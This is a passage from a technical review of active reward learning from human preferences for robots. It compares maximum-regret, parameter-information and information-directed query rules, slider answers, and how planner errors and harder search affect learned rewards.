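The robot shows the person the pair of paths with the highest score and updates the posterior with their answer. The simulations assumed that answers are 85% accurate, so each answer multiplies a weight vector's probability by 0.85 if the vector predicts that answer and by 0.15 otherwise, before rescaling. After the last question, the robot averages the weight vectors under the posterior and plans a path using that average.

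The table gives the returns of three paths under three possible reward functions. Each path is best under one of them.

| Path | Reward 1 (probability 0.3) | Reward 2 (probability 0.2) | Reward 3 (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Q | 2 | 8 | 8.5 |
| S | 9 | 7 | 10 |

If the robot used Q under reward 1, it would earn 2 instead of 10, a regret of $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$. If it used P under reward 2, the regret would be $1 - 4/8 = 0.5$. The score of the pair is therefore

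$$0.3 \times 0.2 \times (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.078.$$

The pair P and S scores 0.030, and the pair Q and S scores 0.028, so the robot asks the person to choose between P and Q.

If the robot picked its path by Thompson sampling, the product of the probabilities would be the chance that it drew $\mathbf{w}_P$ while $\mathbf{w}_Q$ was true. The scores of all pairs would then add up to the robot's expected regret, and the rule selects the pair that contributes most to it. An error-free answer eliminates at least one of the two weight vectors, which removes that pair's contribution.

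But the robot doesn't pick its final path by Thompson sampling. With the beliefs in the table, it would choose S, which has the highest expected return, 9.1. Comparing P with S would raise the expected return by 0.3 if the person made no errors, while comparing P with Q would raise it by only 0.2. If errors follow the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the gains fall to 0.06 and zero. Under a value-of-information rule, the robot would therefore ask about P and S. The maximum-regret rule leaves out S because S is a compromise that never does badly. Regan and Boutilier's procedure always considers the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which among these three paths is S.

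The rule also treats each sampled weight vector separately. Before the first question, all 200 vectors are equally likely, so the robot picks the two paths with the largest combined regret. A path that is best for 100 of the vectors gets no extra weight for their combined probability.

### Why a difference is safer than a ratio

The ratio stops making sense when returns are negative. Suppose we subtract 12 from the return of every path in the table. This doesn't change which path is better under any reward function, but P's returns under the first two reward functions become −2 and −8, and Q's become −10 and −4. The regret of using P under reward 2 is then $1 - (-8)/(-4) = -1$, and that of using Q under reward 1 is $1 - (-10)/(-2) = -4$. The pair's score falls to −0.3. Showing the same path twice would score zero, so the formula ranks a meaningless question above a useful one. If the best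 return is zero, the ratio is undefined.

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, kept the rule but defined regret as a difference:

$$R(P \mid \mathbf{w}_Q) = G_Q(Q) - G_Q(P).$$

In the example, the regrets are 8 and 4 and the score is $0.06 \times 12 = 0.72$, with or without the charge.

The two definitions can also disagree when all returns are positive. For example, each path in another pair might earn 100 under its own weights and 90 under the other path's. The ratio regrets then add up to 0.2, but the differences add up to 20. If both pairs are equally probable, using the ratio selects the question about P and Q, while using the difference selects the new pair, where a mistake would lose more return.

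When regret is measured as a difference in reward, doubling all the weights in a vector doubles the regrets but doesn't change how the paths rank. The weight vectors therefore need a common scale, such as the same length. Error-free choices between paths can't determine that scale, because they reveal only the order of the paths.

For tasks with costs instead of rewards, the 2020 paper uses the ratio $c(P, \mathbf{w}_Q) / c(Q, \mathbf{w}_Q)$, which equals 1 when the two paths are equally good. Suppose two weight vectors with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 share a best path. Taken literally, the formula gives this pair a score of $0.18 \times 2 = 0.36$. A third vector with probability 0.1 has a different best path, and using the wrong path would double the cost in either direction. Pairing it with the first vector gives $0.06 \times 4 = 0.24$. The first pair scores higher, so the robot would show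 the person two identical paths. Subtracting 1 from each ratio fixes this by changing the scores to 0 and 0.12.

### What the 2020 simulations found

Wilde and colleagues compared their rule with an existing parameter-information rule on three tasks. They simulated each combination of rule and task 200 times, with ten questions per run. A program answered the questions in place of a person, making more errors when two paths were similar in value. They mainly measured path error, as a fraction of the best path's value.

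In Driver, a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle, and four features describe the car's path: heading, lane keeping, speed and distance to the other vehicle. The maximum-regret rule had lower path error between the second and eighth questions, but the parameter-information rule had slightly lower error at the end. Overall, the two rules were about equal, even though the maximum-regret rule learned less accurate weights.

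The differences were larger when there were more weights to learn, as in Extended Driver, which adds features such as distance travelled, acceleration and minimum speed. The mean and median path error were both close to zero after eight questions with the maximum-regret rule, while the median was still about 0.05 after ten with the parameter-information rule.

In Mobile, a robot crosses a map with 18 areas that the person wants it to use or avoid, so there are 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time. Although neither rule learned the weights well, the maximum-regret rule found the best path in nearly every run within five questions. The parameter-information rule took eight questions to reach a median error of zero, when its mean error was still about 0.15.

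Mobile is easier than you would expect from its 19 weights, because each version of the task had only 5 to 32 stored paths to choose from. Five paths make ten possible pairs. In Driver and Extended Driver, the parameter-information rule chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths, while the maximum-regret rule chose from paths that were each optimal for some weights. Wilde and colleagues report that giving the parameter-information rule optimal paths too made no difference in these two tasks.

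The simulations didn't compare either rule with random questions on any of the three tasks, so they don't show how much either rule gained by selecting its questions. Other researchers who reimplemented the maximum-regret rule got weaker results.

### Does a good path in training mean a good path elsewhere?

To test how well the results carried over, Wilde and colleagues drew 40 simulated users for Driver and 200 estimates of each user's weights. They measured the errors in the training scene and in five new scenes where the other car started from a different place. Path error in training predicted error in the new scenes far better than weight error did. The same was true in Extended Driver, where the correlations were 0.80 for path error and 0.27 for weight error.

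Neither error predicted performance on new trips in Mobile, because each penalty there applies to one part of the map. A robot can find the best route between two points without learning anything about areas it will cross on another trip. In driving, by contrast, features such as speed and heading matter in every scene.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* makes the general point: a limit on regret for one set of options usually says nothing about regret for another. A limit on the error in the weights does carry over. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also identifies a case where low regret guarantees accurate weights. Suppose the true weights $\mathbf{u}$ and the estimate $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ both have length 1 and no negative entries, and that every vector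 of this kind is also an available option. The best option under $\mathbf{u}$ is then $\mathbf{u}$ itself, so the regret of choosing $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is

$$\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{u}} = 1 - \mathbf{u} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{u}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \mathbf{u} - \hat{\mathbf{u}} \rVert^2.$$

If the regret is at most $\epsilon^2 / 2$, the weights are off by at most $\epsilon$. Here every weight vector has its own best option, so there are no equivalence regions and the learner has to estimate every weight.

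### Are the questions easier to answer?

Maximum-regret pairs tend to differ a lot in value, which should make them easier to compare correctly. In Driver, the simulated person answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 under the parameter-information rule, even though that rule was also designed to produce easy questions. The probabilities were 0.96 and 0.92 in Extended Driver, and 0.99 for both rules in Mobile.

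The questions aren't guaranteed to be easy, since the true reward function may be neither of the two used to choose the question. In the table above, P and Q differ by 8 under reward 1 but by only 0.5 under reward 3, the most likely one. With $\beta = 1$, a person with reward 3 would choose correctly only 62% of the time. In Driver, the questions also sometimes became harder, perhaps because the robot had nearly finished learning and was comparing very similar paths.

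Choosing questions to maximize information can also hide the robot's progress from the person answering them. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) shows that such a rule favours behaviours that earn equal rewards under the robot's current estimate. When rewards are linear and the estimate is nearly right, these behaviours can all earn close to zero. A maximum-regret rule selects only paths that are best under some weight vector, so the person should mostly see good paths as the posterior narrows.

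These probabilities come from a formula for human error. They show how often a simulated person would answer correctly, but not how much effort a real person would need to watch two clips and choose one.

### A slider instead of a choice

A choice between two paths doesn't reveal how much better the preferred one is. In the 2021 paper, Wilde and colleagues let people answer with a slider that runs from −1 for a strong preference for $Q$, through 0 for no preference, to 1 for a strong preference for $P$. Without errors, its position is

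$$\psi = \frac{G(P) - G(Q)}{\alpha\, \delta},$$

cut off at −1 and 1. Here $\delta$ is the largest difference in return between any two paths, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference at which the person moves the slider all the way. If $\delta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a lead of 4 puts the slider at 0.5. The robot knows neither number in advance. It calculates $\delta$ separately for each possible weight vector and estimates $\alpha$ along with the weights.

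An error-free slider answer rules out every weight vector that a simple choice between the same two paths would, and usually more, so the largest possible remaining error is never greater than with a choice. The advantage shrinks at the ends of the slider, where the robot learns only that the difference is at least $\alpha\delta$. This could matter for maximum-regret questions, which favour large differences.

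Wilde and colleagues tested the slider in a version of Extended Driver with ten features and ran each method 284 times. They measured relative reward, which is the learned path's return divided by the best path's return. The figures below come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from those in its main text.

| Rule and type of answer | Relative reward after 5 questions | After 10 | After 20 |
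|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret, slider | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parameter information, slider | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random, slider | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Maximum regret, choice | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Parameter information, choice | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Random, choice | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The choices included an "about equal" option. With both choices and sliders, the maximum-regret rule led after five questions, but the parameter-information rule had caught up or moved slightly ahead by the twentieth. Switching from choices to a slider improved the maximum-regret rule's result after five questions by 0.05, slightly more than its 0.04 lead over the parameter-information rule when both used sliders.

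The maximum-regret rule led to worse predictions of how the simulated person would answer random questions. When answers contained little noise, even random questioning led to better predictions. Wilde and colleagues explain that the rule's questions concentrate on nearly optimal paths, so the answers give little information about how the person would rank mediocre or bad ones. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, likewise recommends regret for finding the best behaviour, not for learning the reward function.

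### Real people have mostly answered other questions

The 2020 paper left a study with real users to future work. The 2021 paper included two user studies, in which 18 and 14 people taught a robot arm how to serve a drink. The studies compared sliders with choices, using questions selected either at random or for the information they would give about the parameters, so neither study tested the maximum-regret rule.

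Slider answers led to much better predictions of participants' next answers than choices did. Participants rated the final paths about equally whichever type of answer they had given, but they found choices easier, with average scores of 4.5 against 3.8 for sliders in one study and 4.6 against 3.6 in the other. Real answers were also noisier than the simulated ones. In a pilot with three people, a noise level of 0.35 fitted best, while the main simulations used 0.1.

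Later robotics research has often used regret for other purposes. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) uses it to decide which weights to plan for. The algorithm starts with weight vectors that each put weight on only one feature, then repeatedly adds a vector where the upper bound on regret is highest. It queries the planner instead of a person, and could supply the paths that a maximum-regret rule compares.

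In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (2026), regret is part of the training signal. The robot gets a penalty when its predicted reward falls below that of a preferred trajectory, and a bonus when it does better. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) uses regret to measure what the robot had learned in a study with 101 participants. It defines regret as a difference and averages it over the robot's beliefs.

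Other recent work still focuses on the reward function. *CRED* (2026) asked participants six questions per task and evaluated the learned rewards by their correlation with the true ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lets the robot direct a person's attention to particular features, but it selects each question for what the answer should reveal about the reward weights.

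## Do these rules need fewer questions than learning the whole reward?

In simulations, rules that aim to identify the best policy usually lead to better behaviour than parameter-information rules after the same number of questions. The advantage is large when much of the reward has no effect on which policy is best, and small when the reward has only a few weights. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments that Lindner and colleagues published in 2021, in which programs rather than people answered the questions.

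### What a fair test needs

A fair test of two acquisition rules gives both learners the same pool of queries, reward model and planner. If one learner chooses among clips of competent driving and the other among clips of random driving, the first may do better because of its clips. A reward model that treats all apples as equally valuable also needs fewer ratings than one that doesn't, whichever rule chooses what to rate.

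The choice of planner matters because experimenters usually judge a learned reward by the policy the planner produces from it. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this mixes faults in the reward with faults in the planner. An exact planner avoids the problem. If both rules use the same approximate planner, neither has a built-in advantage, but the experimenter needs many runs to average out random variation in the planner's results.

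The natural measure is regret, because the claim is about how well the agent behaves. The accuracy of the learned weights is a poor substitute. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives an example in which a robot drives at constant speed along smooth curves. The user cares equally about short paths and gentle ones, so the true weights are 0.5 each. One estimate is 0.4 and 0.6, and another is 0.6 and 0.4. The usual measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.98 for both estimates. On one trip, the regret is 0.08 with the first estimate and 0.52 with the second. On a trip to a different goal, it is 0.17 with the first and zero with the second.

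Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that regret can be arbitrarily large however close the cosine is to 1, unless it is exactly 1. They checked how often this matters by drawing random weights for three robot tasks. The correlation between the cosine and the reward the robot earned averaged between 0.41 and 0.45, but ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 across individual users and task instances.

The claim is about the number of questions, so the best comparison would be how many each rule needs to reach the same regret. But published figures often give regret after a fixed number of questions. If one rule has a regret of 2 after 20 questions and another has a regret of 13, the first is clearly ahead, but the second might need 25 questions or 200 to reach a regret of 2.

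### Lower regret from a less accurate reward

Lindner and colleagues came closest to a fair test in their smallest worlds, where every rule chose questions from the same pool and used the same Gaussian process model and exact planner. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

In Gridworld, a board of 100 cells holds two objects of each of ten types. Each type has a random value between −1 and 1, and the agent has to find the most valuable object. In one version the agent can ask for ratings of cells, and in another it can ask for comparisons between cells. With a limited number of questions, the information-directed rule found better policies than random selection, the parameter-information rule, and expected policy divergence.

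Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent needs fewer questions partly because it can't reach some objects and so doesn't need to ask about them. This probably accounts for little of the reduction. A wall separates two neighbouring cells only 30% of the time, so on average fewer than two of the 100 cells have walls on every side. Even if an apple were walled in, asking about it would reveal the value of the other apple.

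The saving more likely comes from the agent needing to find only the best type, not the exact values of the others. Once a type looks poor, few plausible reward functions make it the best target, so the candidates rarely include policies that head for it. A parameter-information rule, by contrast, keeps selecting questions that refine that type's value.

Chain is a row of 20 states. In the first ten, both actions move the agent to the right, so it has no choice. In the last ten, it can move left or right. Ratings from the first half therefore help mainly when they reveal something about similar states nearby, but a parameter-information rule queries both halves equally.

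The information-directed rule reached lower regret in both worlds, although its reward model usually had a larger average error over all states. The rule is designed to make this trade-off. Comparing the rules by reward error alone would usually have reversed their ranking.

### Driving left little to ignore

The information-directed rule had a much smaller lead in Driver, the three-lane highway simulator from the maximum-regret experiments. Lindner and colleagues drew 200 random reward functions, found the best driving policy for each and let every rule choose among all 19,900 pairs of these policies. The information-directed rule again found better policies with fewer questions, but the researchers describe its advantage over the parameter-information rule as small.

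The reward in Driver depends on only four features, and most of them matter on most drives, so an agent that has learned which policy is best has also learned much of the reward. This fits the 2020 simulations by Wilde and colleagues, in which the maximum-regret rule did as well as the parameter-information rule in Driver and did better only in tasks with more weights.

The pool may also have narrowed the gap. Every policy in it was best under some reward function, so even the parameter-information rule couldn't select questions about driving that nobody would want. This effect is probably minor, though, since Wilde and colleagues found that using optimal paths with the parameter-information rule made no difference in the same simulator.

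### A corridor that rewards asking in the right order

The largest differences came from two tasks that Lindner and colleagues built in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A robot swims (Swimmer-Corridor) or walks on four legs (Ant-Corridor) from the left end of a 13-cell corridor to a goal cell, where it has to stop. The reward has 39 weights, three for each cell, and the agent asks for ratings of short clips. Every rule chose from clips of the same exploration policy, which moved along the whole corridor. The table shows regret after 20 ratings.

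| Rule | Swimmer-Corridor | Ant-Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Parameter information | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 ± 0.8 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| Information-directed | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |

The parameter-information rule did no better than random selection here, and in Ant-Corridor it seems to have done worse. Random selection is therefore the fairest baseline for judging the benefit of the information-directed rule. The figures for the swimmer are 2.4 with the information-directed rule and 11.8 with random selection, and those for the ant are 2.2 and 15. These gaps are far larger than the margins of error.

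The rule did so well because of the order of its questions. It first selected clips from near the starting cell, then moved along the corridor as the robot's policy improved. The other rules spread 20 questions over the whole corridor. Learning the correct reward for the tenth cell doesn't help a robot that has learned the wrong reward for the first few.

This order arises without being programmed into the rule, because a random reward function rarely sends the robot far. If each cell were equally likely to favour going forward or turning back, only one draw in 16 would take the robot as far as the fifth cell. The candidate policies therefore differ mainly near the start at first, so the rule asks there. This also makes the corridor a very favourable case. The order of the questions should matter less where an agent can reach everything from the start.

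The information-directed rule had lower regret but took about 40 hours per run, compared with two or three for the others, mostly because it kept replanning its candidate policies.

### Eight standard tasks with mixed results

Lindner and colleagues then tested the neural-network version on eight standard MuJoCo tasks, such as running, hopping and balancing a pole. They ran each rule five times per task, with 1,400 comparisons of clips in each run. They scored the final policies on a scale from 0, for random actions, to 100, for a policy trained on the true reward.

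On average across the eight tasks, the information-directed rule learned good policies significantly faster than random selection and the parameter-information rule. It was clearly better in Hopper, about level in Walker2d, and worse than random selection in a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot has to run. With only five runs each, some of this variation between tasks could be chance.

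HalfCheetah was also the only task on which Lindner and colleagues tuned their settings. They chose the number of question batches that worked best with random selection, then chose how often to update the candidate policies based on what worked best for the information-directed rule. Tuning on one task usually makes a method look better there than elsewhere, but HalfCheetah was one of the rule's failures, so overfitting to it can't explain the rule's better average. Tuning the number of batches for random selection may have helped that baseline on HalfCheetah in particular.

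A bigger concern is that the learners chose from different pools of questions. The information-directed learner drew possible questions from clips of its main policy and its three candidates, while the other learners had only clips of the main policy. To check how much this mattered, Lindner and colleagues ran the information-directed learner without the extra clips. The clips helped in most tasks, but in Swimmer the learner did better without them. Lindner and colleagues concluded that much of the variation might come from which questions the agent considers.

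That check takes the extra clips away from the information-directed learner but doesn't give them to the other learners. A parameter-information rule might also have improved if it could choose from the richer pool, and testing one would have separated the effect of the rule from the effect of the pool. The test would have taken a lot of computing time, because it would have required training candidate policies for that rule as well. The information-directed learner already took about 80 hours per run on a graphics processor, compared with 20 for the others.

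### Simulated answers and rebuilt rivals

In all these experiments, a program computed the answers from the true reward. In Driver, the program followed the linear answer model that the learner assumed, in which the chance of a correct choice rises in proportion to the difference between the options. If two options differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program picks the better one only 55% of the time. The learner would need about 270 repeated answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability, while a real person who noticed the difference might answer correctly the first time.

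This makes the numbers of questions in these experiments a poor guide to how many a person would have to answer. It doesn't obviously favour one rule, because all of them received the same kind of answers, but the ranking could change with real people if one rule's questions were harder to judge than another's.

The comparison with other rules that consider policies is weaker than the comparison with the parameter-information rule. Lindner and colleagues had to adapt expected policy divergence because most of their planners return policies that always take the same action in a given state, and the original divergence isn't well defined for such policies. In the small worlds, they counted the states in which two policies act differently, which may have weakened the rule unnecessarily.

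Lindner and colleagues also rebuilt the maximum-regret rule, which did worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported. The rule works only with comparisons of complete trajectories, so Driver was the only task described here on which it could be tested. Lindner and colleagues suggest that their reward model, environment or version of the rule may have differed from the original. They couldn't investigate further because Wilde and colleagues had not released their code.

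Lindner and colleagues' version differed from the original in at least two ways. They measured regret as a difference instead of a ratio, on the advice of the original developers, and they replaced the original's simple probability model with a Gaussian process. The second change probably didn't cause the poor result, since preliminary tests with the simple model gave similar results. The result is therefore weak evidence against maximum regret as an idea. It came from one task, and in that task the maximum-regret rule hadn't beaten the parameter-information rule in its developers' own tests either.

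### Learning the reward only as far as it matters

Later work by other researchers supports the criticism of parameter-information rules, although it doesn't repeat the 2021 experiments. Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a function $f(r, r')$ that measures how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand. Their rule then asks the question that should make the remaining reward functions most similar:

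$$q^* \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{r, r' \sim P(\cdot \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \{(q, y)\})}\big[f(r, r')\big]\Big].$$

Ideally, $f$ would compare the learned reward with the true one. The agent doesn't know the true reward, so it draws $r'$ from the posterior as a stand-in. Taken literally, the formula requires new draws for every possible answer to every possible question. Ellis and colleagues avoid this by drawing reward functions once from the current posterior and weighting each pair by how well both members predict the answer:

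$$\sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r, r'}\big[P(y \mid q, r)\, P(y \mid q, r')\, f(r, r')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{r''}\big[P(y \mid q, r'')\big]}.$$

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the answer twice, once for $r$ and once for $r'$. Averaging over the answers multiplies by that probability once, so one factor of it remains in the denominator.

In the food gridworld, suppose the person prefers either apple or corn and, independently, either cherry or pear, giving four equally likely reward functions. Let $f$ be 0 if two reward functions favour the same route and −1 if they favour different ones. An error-free answer to "cherry or pear?" leaves two reward functions that favour different routes. Two random draws from these disagree half the time, so the question scores −0.5, the same as asking nothing. "Apple or corn?" scores 0, the maximum, because the two reward functions left after its answer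 favour the same route. A parameter-information rule would score both questions equally, because each answer provides one bit of information about the reward.

If $f$ is the logarithm of a reward function's posterior probability, the formula becomes the parameter-information rule. The two rules can therefore share everything except $f$, so comparing them isolates the effect of $f$. This approach also needs no planner if $f$ doesn't depend on optimal policies.

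Ellis and colleagues tested three definitions of similarity. Under the first, two reward functions are similar if they predict the same answers to a chosen set of comparisons. The second uses a distance called EPIC, which is unaffected by changes that never alter the optimal policy, such as rescaling and potential shaping. The third compares how the two reward functions rank a set of trajectories. They ran the tests on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language task with real data. The new rule outperformed the parameter-information rule by up to 85% in learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

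That figure is the best case, not an average. None of the three definitions measures the regret of the best policy, so the results are better evidence against learning every parameter than for learning only what the best policy needs. They are still notable because Erdem Bıyık, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped establish parameter information as the standard rule for comparing trajectories.

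Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem in agents that train a policy while they learn the reward. Questions chosen to improve the reward model overall may have little to do with what the current policy needs to learn next, like questions about the far end of the corridor when the robot hasn't left the start. They match the questions to the policy and change how the agent reuses past experience in training. They report substantial savings in human feedback and interaction with the environment, but these come from the two changes together, so they don't measure how much the choice of questions contributes.

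### Two papers from 2026 still ask about the weights

Despite this evidence, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep the parameter-information rule in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* and make it practical for large neural networks. Biyik also co-wrote the 2024 criticism. The rule requires samples from the posterior over the network's parameters. With 10,000 parameters, a full Gaussian posterior has a covariance matrix with 100 million entries. Zhou and Biyik restrict the uncertainty to a much smaller set of directions in parameter space. With 100 directions, the matrix has only 10,000 entries. After each answer, they update the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

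They compare this method with four other ways of representing a neural network's uncertainty, including training several networks independently. Their method needed no more questions than the best of these, ran much faster, and produced policies about as good as those from the other methods. None of the four is a policy-directed rule, so the comparison doesn't test whether uncertainty about the parameters is the right thing to reduce.

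The two approaches could be combined, because other acquisition rules can use the same posterior samples. The directions can also involve every layer of the network, which might help the neural version of information-directed reward learning, since it treats only the last layer as uncertain. However, Zhou and Biyik train their policies from fixed recordings, so an information-directed rule would have to estimate how often each candidate policy visits each state without running it.

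*Asking Smarter Questions* also keeps the parameter-information rule but changes the robot's starting beliefs. Someone who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee may avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to a person. The robot first works out which features the person demonstrated well. It stays confident about the weights of those features, becomes completely uncertain about the weights of the poorly demonstrated ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant ones are close to zero. It then uses the usual information-gain formula, unchanged, to select questions about the poorly demonstrated features.

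In simulation, *Asking Smarter Questions* reports rewards 13.0% higher than with the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage in any setting was 30.8%. These rewards are the average true reward of the 20 trajectories that the learner ranked highest, which is closer to behaviour than weight error is. The new method also learned faster than a baseline that kept the original beliefs and chose questions to learn only about the poorly taught weights. Asking about the right weights was apparently not enough when the robot's starting beliefs about them were wrong. A policy-directed rule could have the same problem, since it would draw its candidate policies from those beliefs.

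The paper also includes a study in which 12 people each answered ten questions per task in each of four conditions. Both the corrected beliefs and a short explanation of what to focus on significantly improved the learned reward. But the rule for choosing questions was the same in every condition, and the simulations didn't include a policy-directed rule either. The robot doesn't check whether a poorly taught weight could change the best trajectory. For example, questions about the coffee's distance from people are wasted if every good route keeps it far from them.

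### A reward for one environment

Lindner and colleagues concede that their method may not be the best choice for learning a reward that generalizes, because they designed it to find a good policy in a single environment. They present it as a complement to existing methods.

Low regret in the training environment does not guarantee low regret elsewhere. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that an imperfect reward estimate can earn almost all of the available reward in training and almost none in some other environment. In simulations, they compared the shares of the best reward that an estimate earned in different instances of the same task. The correlation between instances averaged 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks, 0.48 in Driver and 0.44 for a mobile robot.

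The Driver result is much less encouraging than the 0.92 that Wilde and colleagues found in 2020 for path error in the same simulator. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the later one averages over many users and scenes and the weights were sampled differently. The rank correlation for the later Driver result was higher, at 0.76, so the order of the estimates was preserved better than the size of their errors.

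A designer who knows where the agent will work can account for those settings in the acquisition rule. Ellis and colleagues do this by asking about trajectories from one setting while measuring similarity on trajectories from the target setting. For example, a person could answer questions about a simulated robot, and the rule would choose the questions that matter most for the real one.

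## How much does an imperfect planner harm the choice of questions?

Every rule that compares policies needs a planner to produce them. Exact planners exist for small gridworlds, but in most continuous tasks a planner finds a good policy, not necessarily the best one. Planning errors lower the return of the agent's final policy. They can also put the wrong policies on the candidate list, so that the agent asks questions about a choice it doesn't have to make.

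### A loss that answers can't remove

Let $\bar G(\pi)$ be the return of a policy under the learned reward, and let $G(\pi)$ be its true return as before. Suppose the planner's policy $\pi$ comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return under the learned reward. Suppose also that the learned difference in return between the true optimum $\pi^*$ and $\pi$ is off by at most $\delta$. Then

$$G(\pi^*) - G(\pi) = \underbrace{\bar G(\pi^*) - \bar G(\pi)}_{\leq\, \epsilon} + \underbrace{\big[G(\pi^*) - G(\pi)\big] - \big[\bar G(\pi^*) - \bar G(\pi)\big]}_{\leq\, \delta} \leq \epsilon + \delta.$$

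The first part is at most $\epsilon$ because $\pi^*$ can't score higher than the best policy under the learned reward. Asking questions reduces $\delta$ but doesn't change $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 3$ and $\delta = 2$, the agent could lose up to 5, and even perfect knowledge of the reward would only lower that limit to 3.

Measured regret can leave out part of this loss. When Lindner and colleagues did not know the optimal policy, they measured regret against a policy they had trained on the true reward. If that policy was also suboptimal, the reported regret is too low by the difference between its return and the optimal return.

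A smaller $\epsilon$ can require far more computation. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs* (2022) considers tasks in which $d$ features predict the value of every policy up to a small error $\eta$. For some of these tasks, a planner that guarantees a loss of at most $\alpha$ needs at least $\exp\big(c\, d\, (\eta / (\alpha(1-\gamma)))^2\big)$ calls to the simulator, where $c$ is a constant, so halving $\alpha$ multiplies the exponent by four.

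### Harder search can find the reward's mistakes

The two terms of the bound are linked, because $\delta$ depends on which policy the planner returns. A stronger planner may find a policy whose learned reward is far too high. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots by holding a learned reward fixed and varying how hard the planner searched.

The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it generates 256 plans by adding noise to that policy's next 20 actions, scores them with the learned reward, and executes the first action of their weighted average. Gentle search weights the plans fairly evenly, while hard search gives nearly all the weight to the top-scoring ones. The table shows average true returns.

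| Task and training labels | Imitation policy alone | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
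| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the true reward, hard search beat the imitation policy on every task here except Hopper, where the robot tends to fall and a 20-step plan is too short to reveal an upcoming fall. With the learned rewards, hard search did worse than gentle search on all of them. The pattern isn't universal, since search helped in a window-opening task regardless of how many labels the reward model had.

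Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on how wrong the planner's estimate of its own gain can be. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the learned reward's error across the $N$ sampled plans, and let $p_i$ be the weight on plan $i$. The estimated gain over using all plans equally is off by at most

$$\sigma_e \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (N p_i - 1)^2}.$$

The square root is zero if all plans have equal weight, about 1.7 if the planner spreads its weight over the best 64 of 256 plans, and about 16 if it uses only the top one. So the same reward error can do roughly nine times as much damage when the planner uses only the top plan as when it spreads its weight over the best 64. Bakshi and Bose used an AI model for their derivations, but this one is easy to check because it applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality only once.

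The drawer stayed shut in all 20 hard-search runs with human labels, even though the reward model trained on those labels predicted held-out human choices with 97% accuracy. Further tests suggested that the failures came from the 55 pairs of clips, out of 300, that the person couldn't tell apart. When the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true return, the robot opened the drawer in six of ten runs, but it never did when they left those 55 out. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to success because planning depended on getting the order of the close pairs right.

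When half of a budget of 500 synthetic labels went to clips from the planner's own runs, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. This supports drawing possible questions from the current planner's behaviour, as the neural version of information-directed reward learning does. But no acquisition rule chose those clips, and most settings had only ten runs.

### A dispute that only the planner sees

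Planner errors can also make two reward functions appear to favor different policies when they favor the same one. Suppose a robot considers two reward functions equally likely, and policy A is better than policy B under both.

| Policy | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 7 |

The planner correctly finds A for reward 1 but mistakenly returns B for reward 2, so the maximum-regret rule treats A and B as the optimal policies for the two rewards. Measured as a difference, the regret of using B under reward 1 is $10 - 6 = 4$, and the computed regret of using A under reward 2 is $7 - 10 = -3$. These sum to 1. Multiplying by both probabilities gives the pair a score of 0.25, whereas it would score zero if the planner had found A for both rewards.

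The question can't distinguish the two reward functions, because both predict that the person will choose A. If the robot assumes that the person answers correctly 85% of the time, the answer multiplies the probabilities of both reward functions by the same factor, so the pair keeps its score. If that was the highest score in this round, the robot may well ask the same question again in the next.

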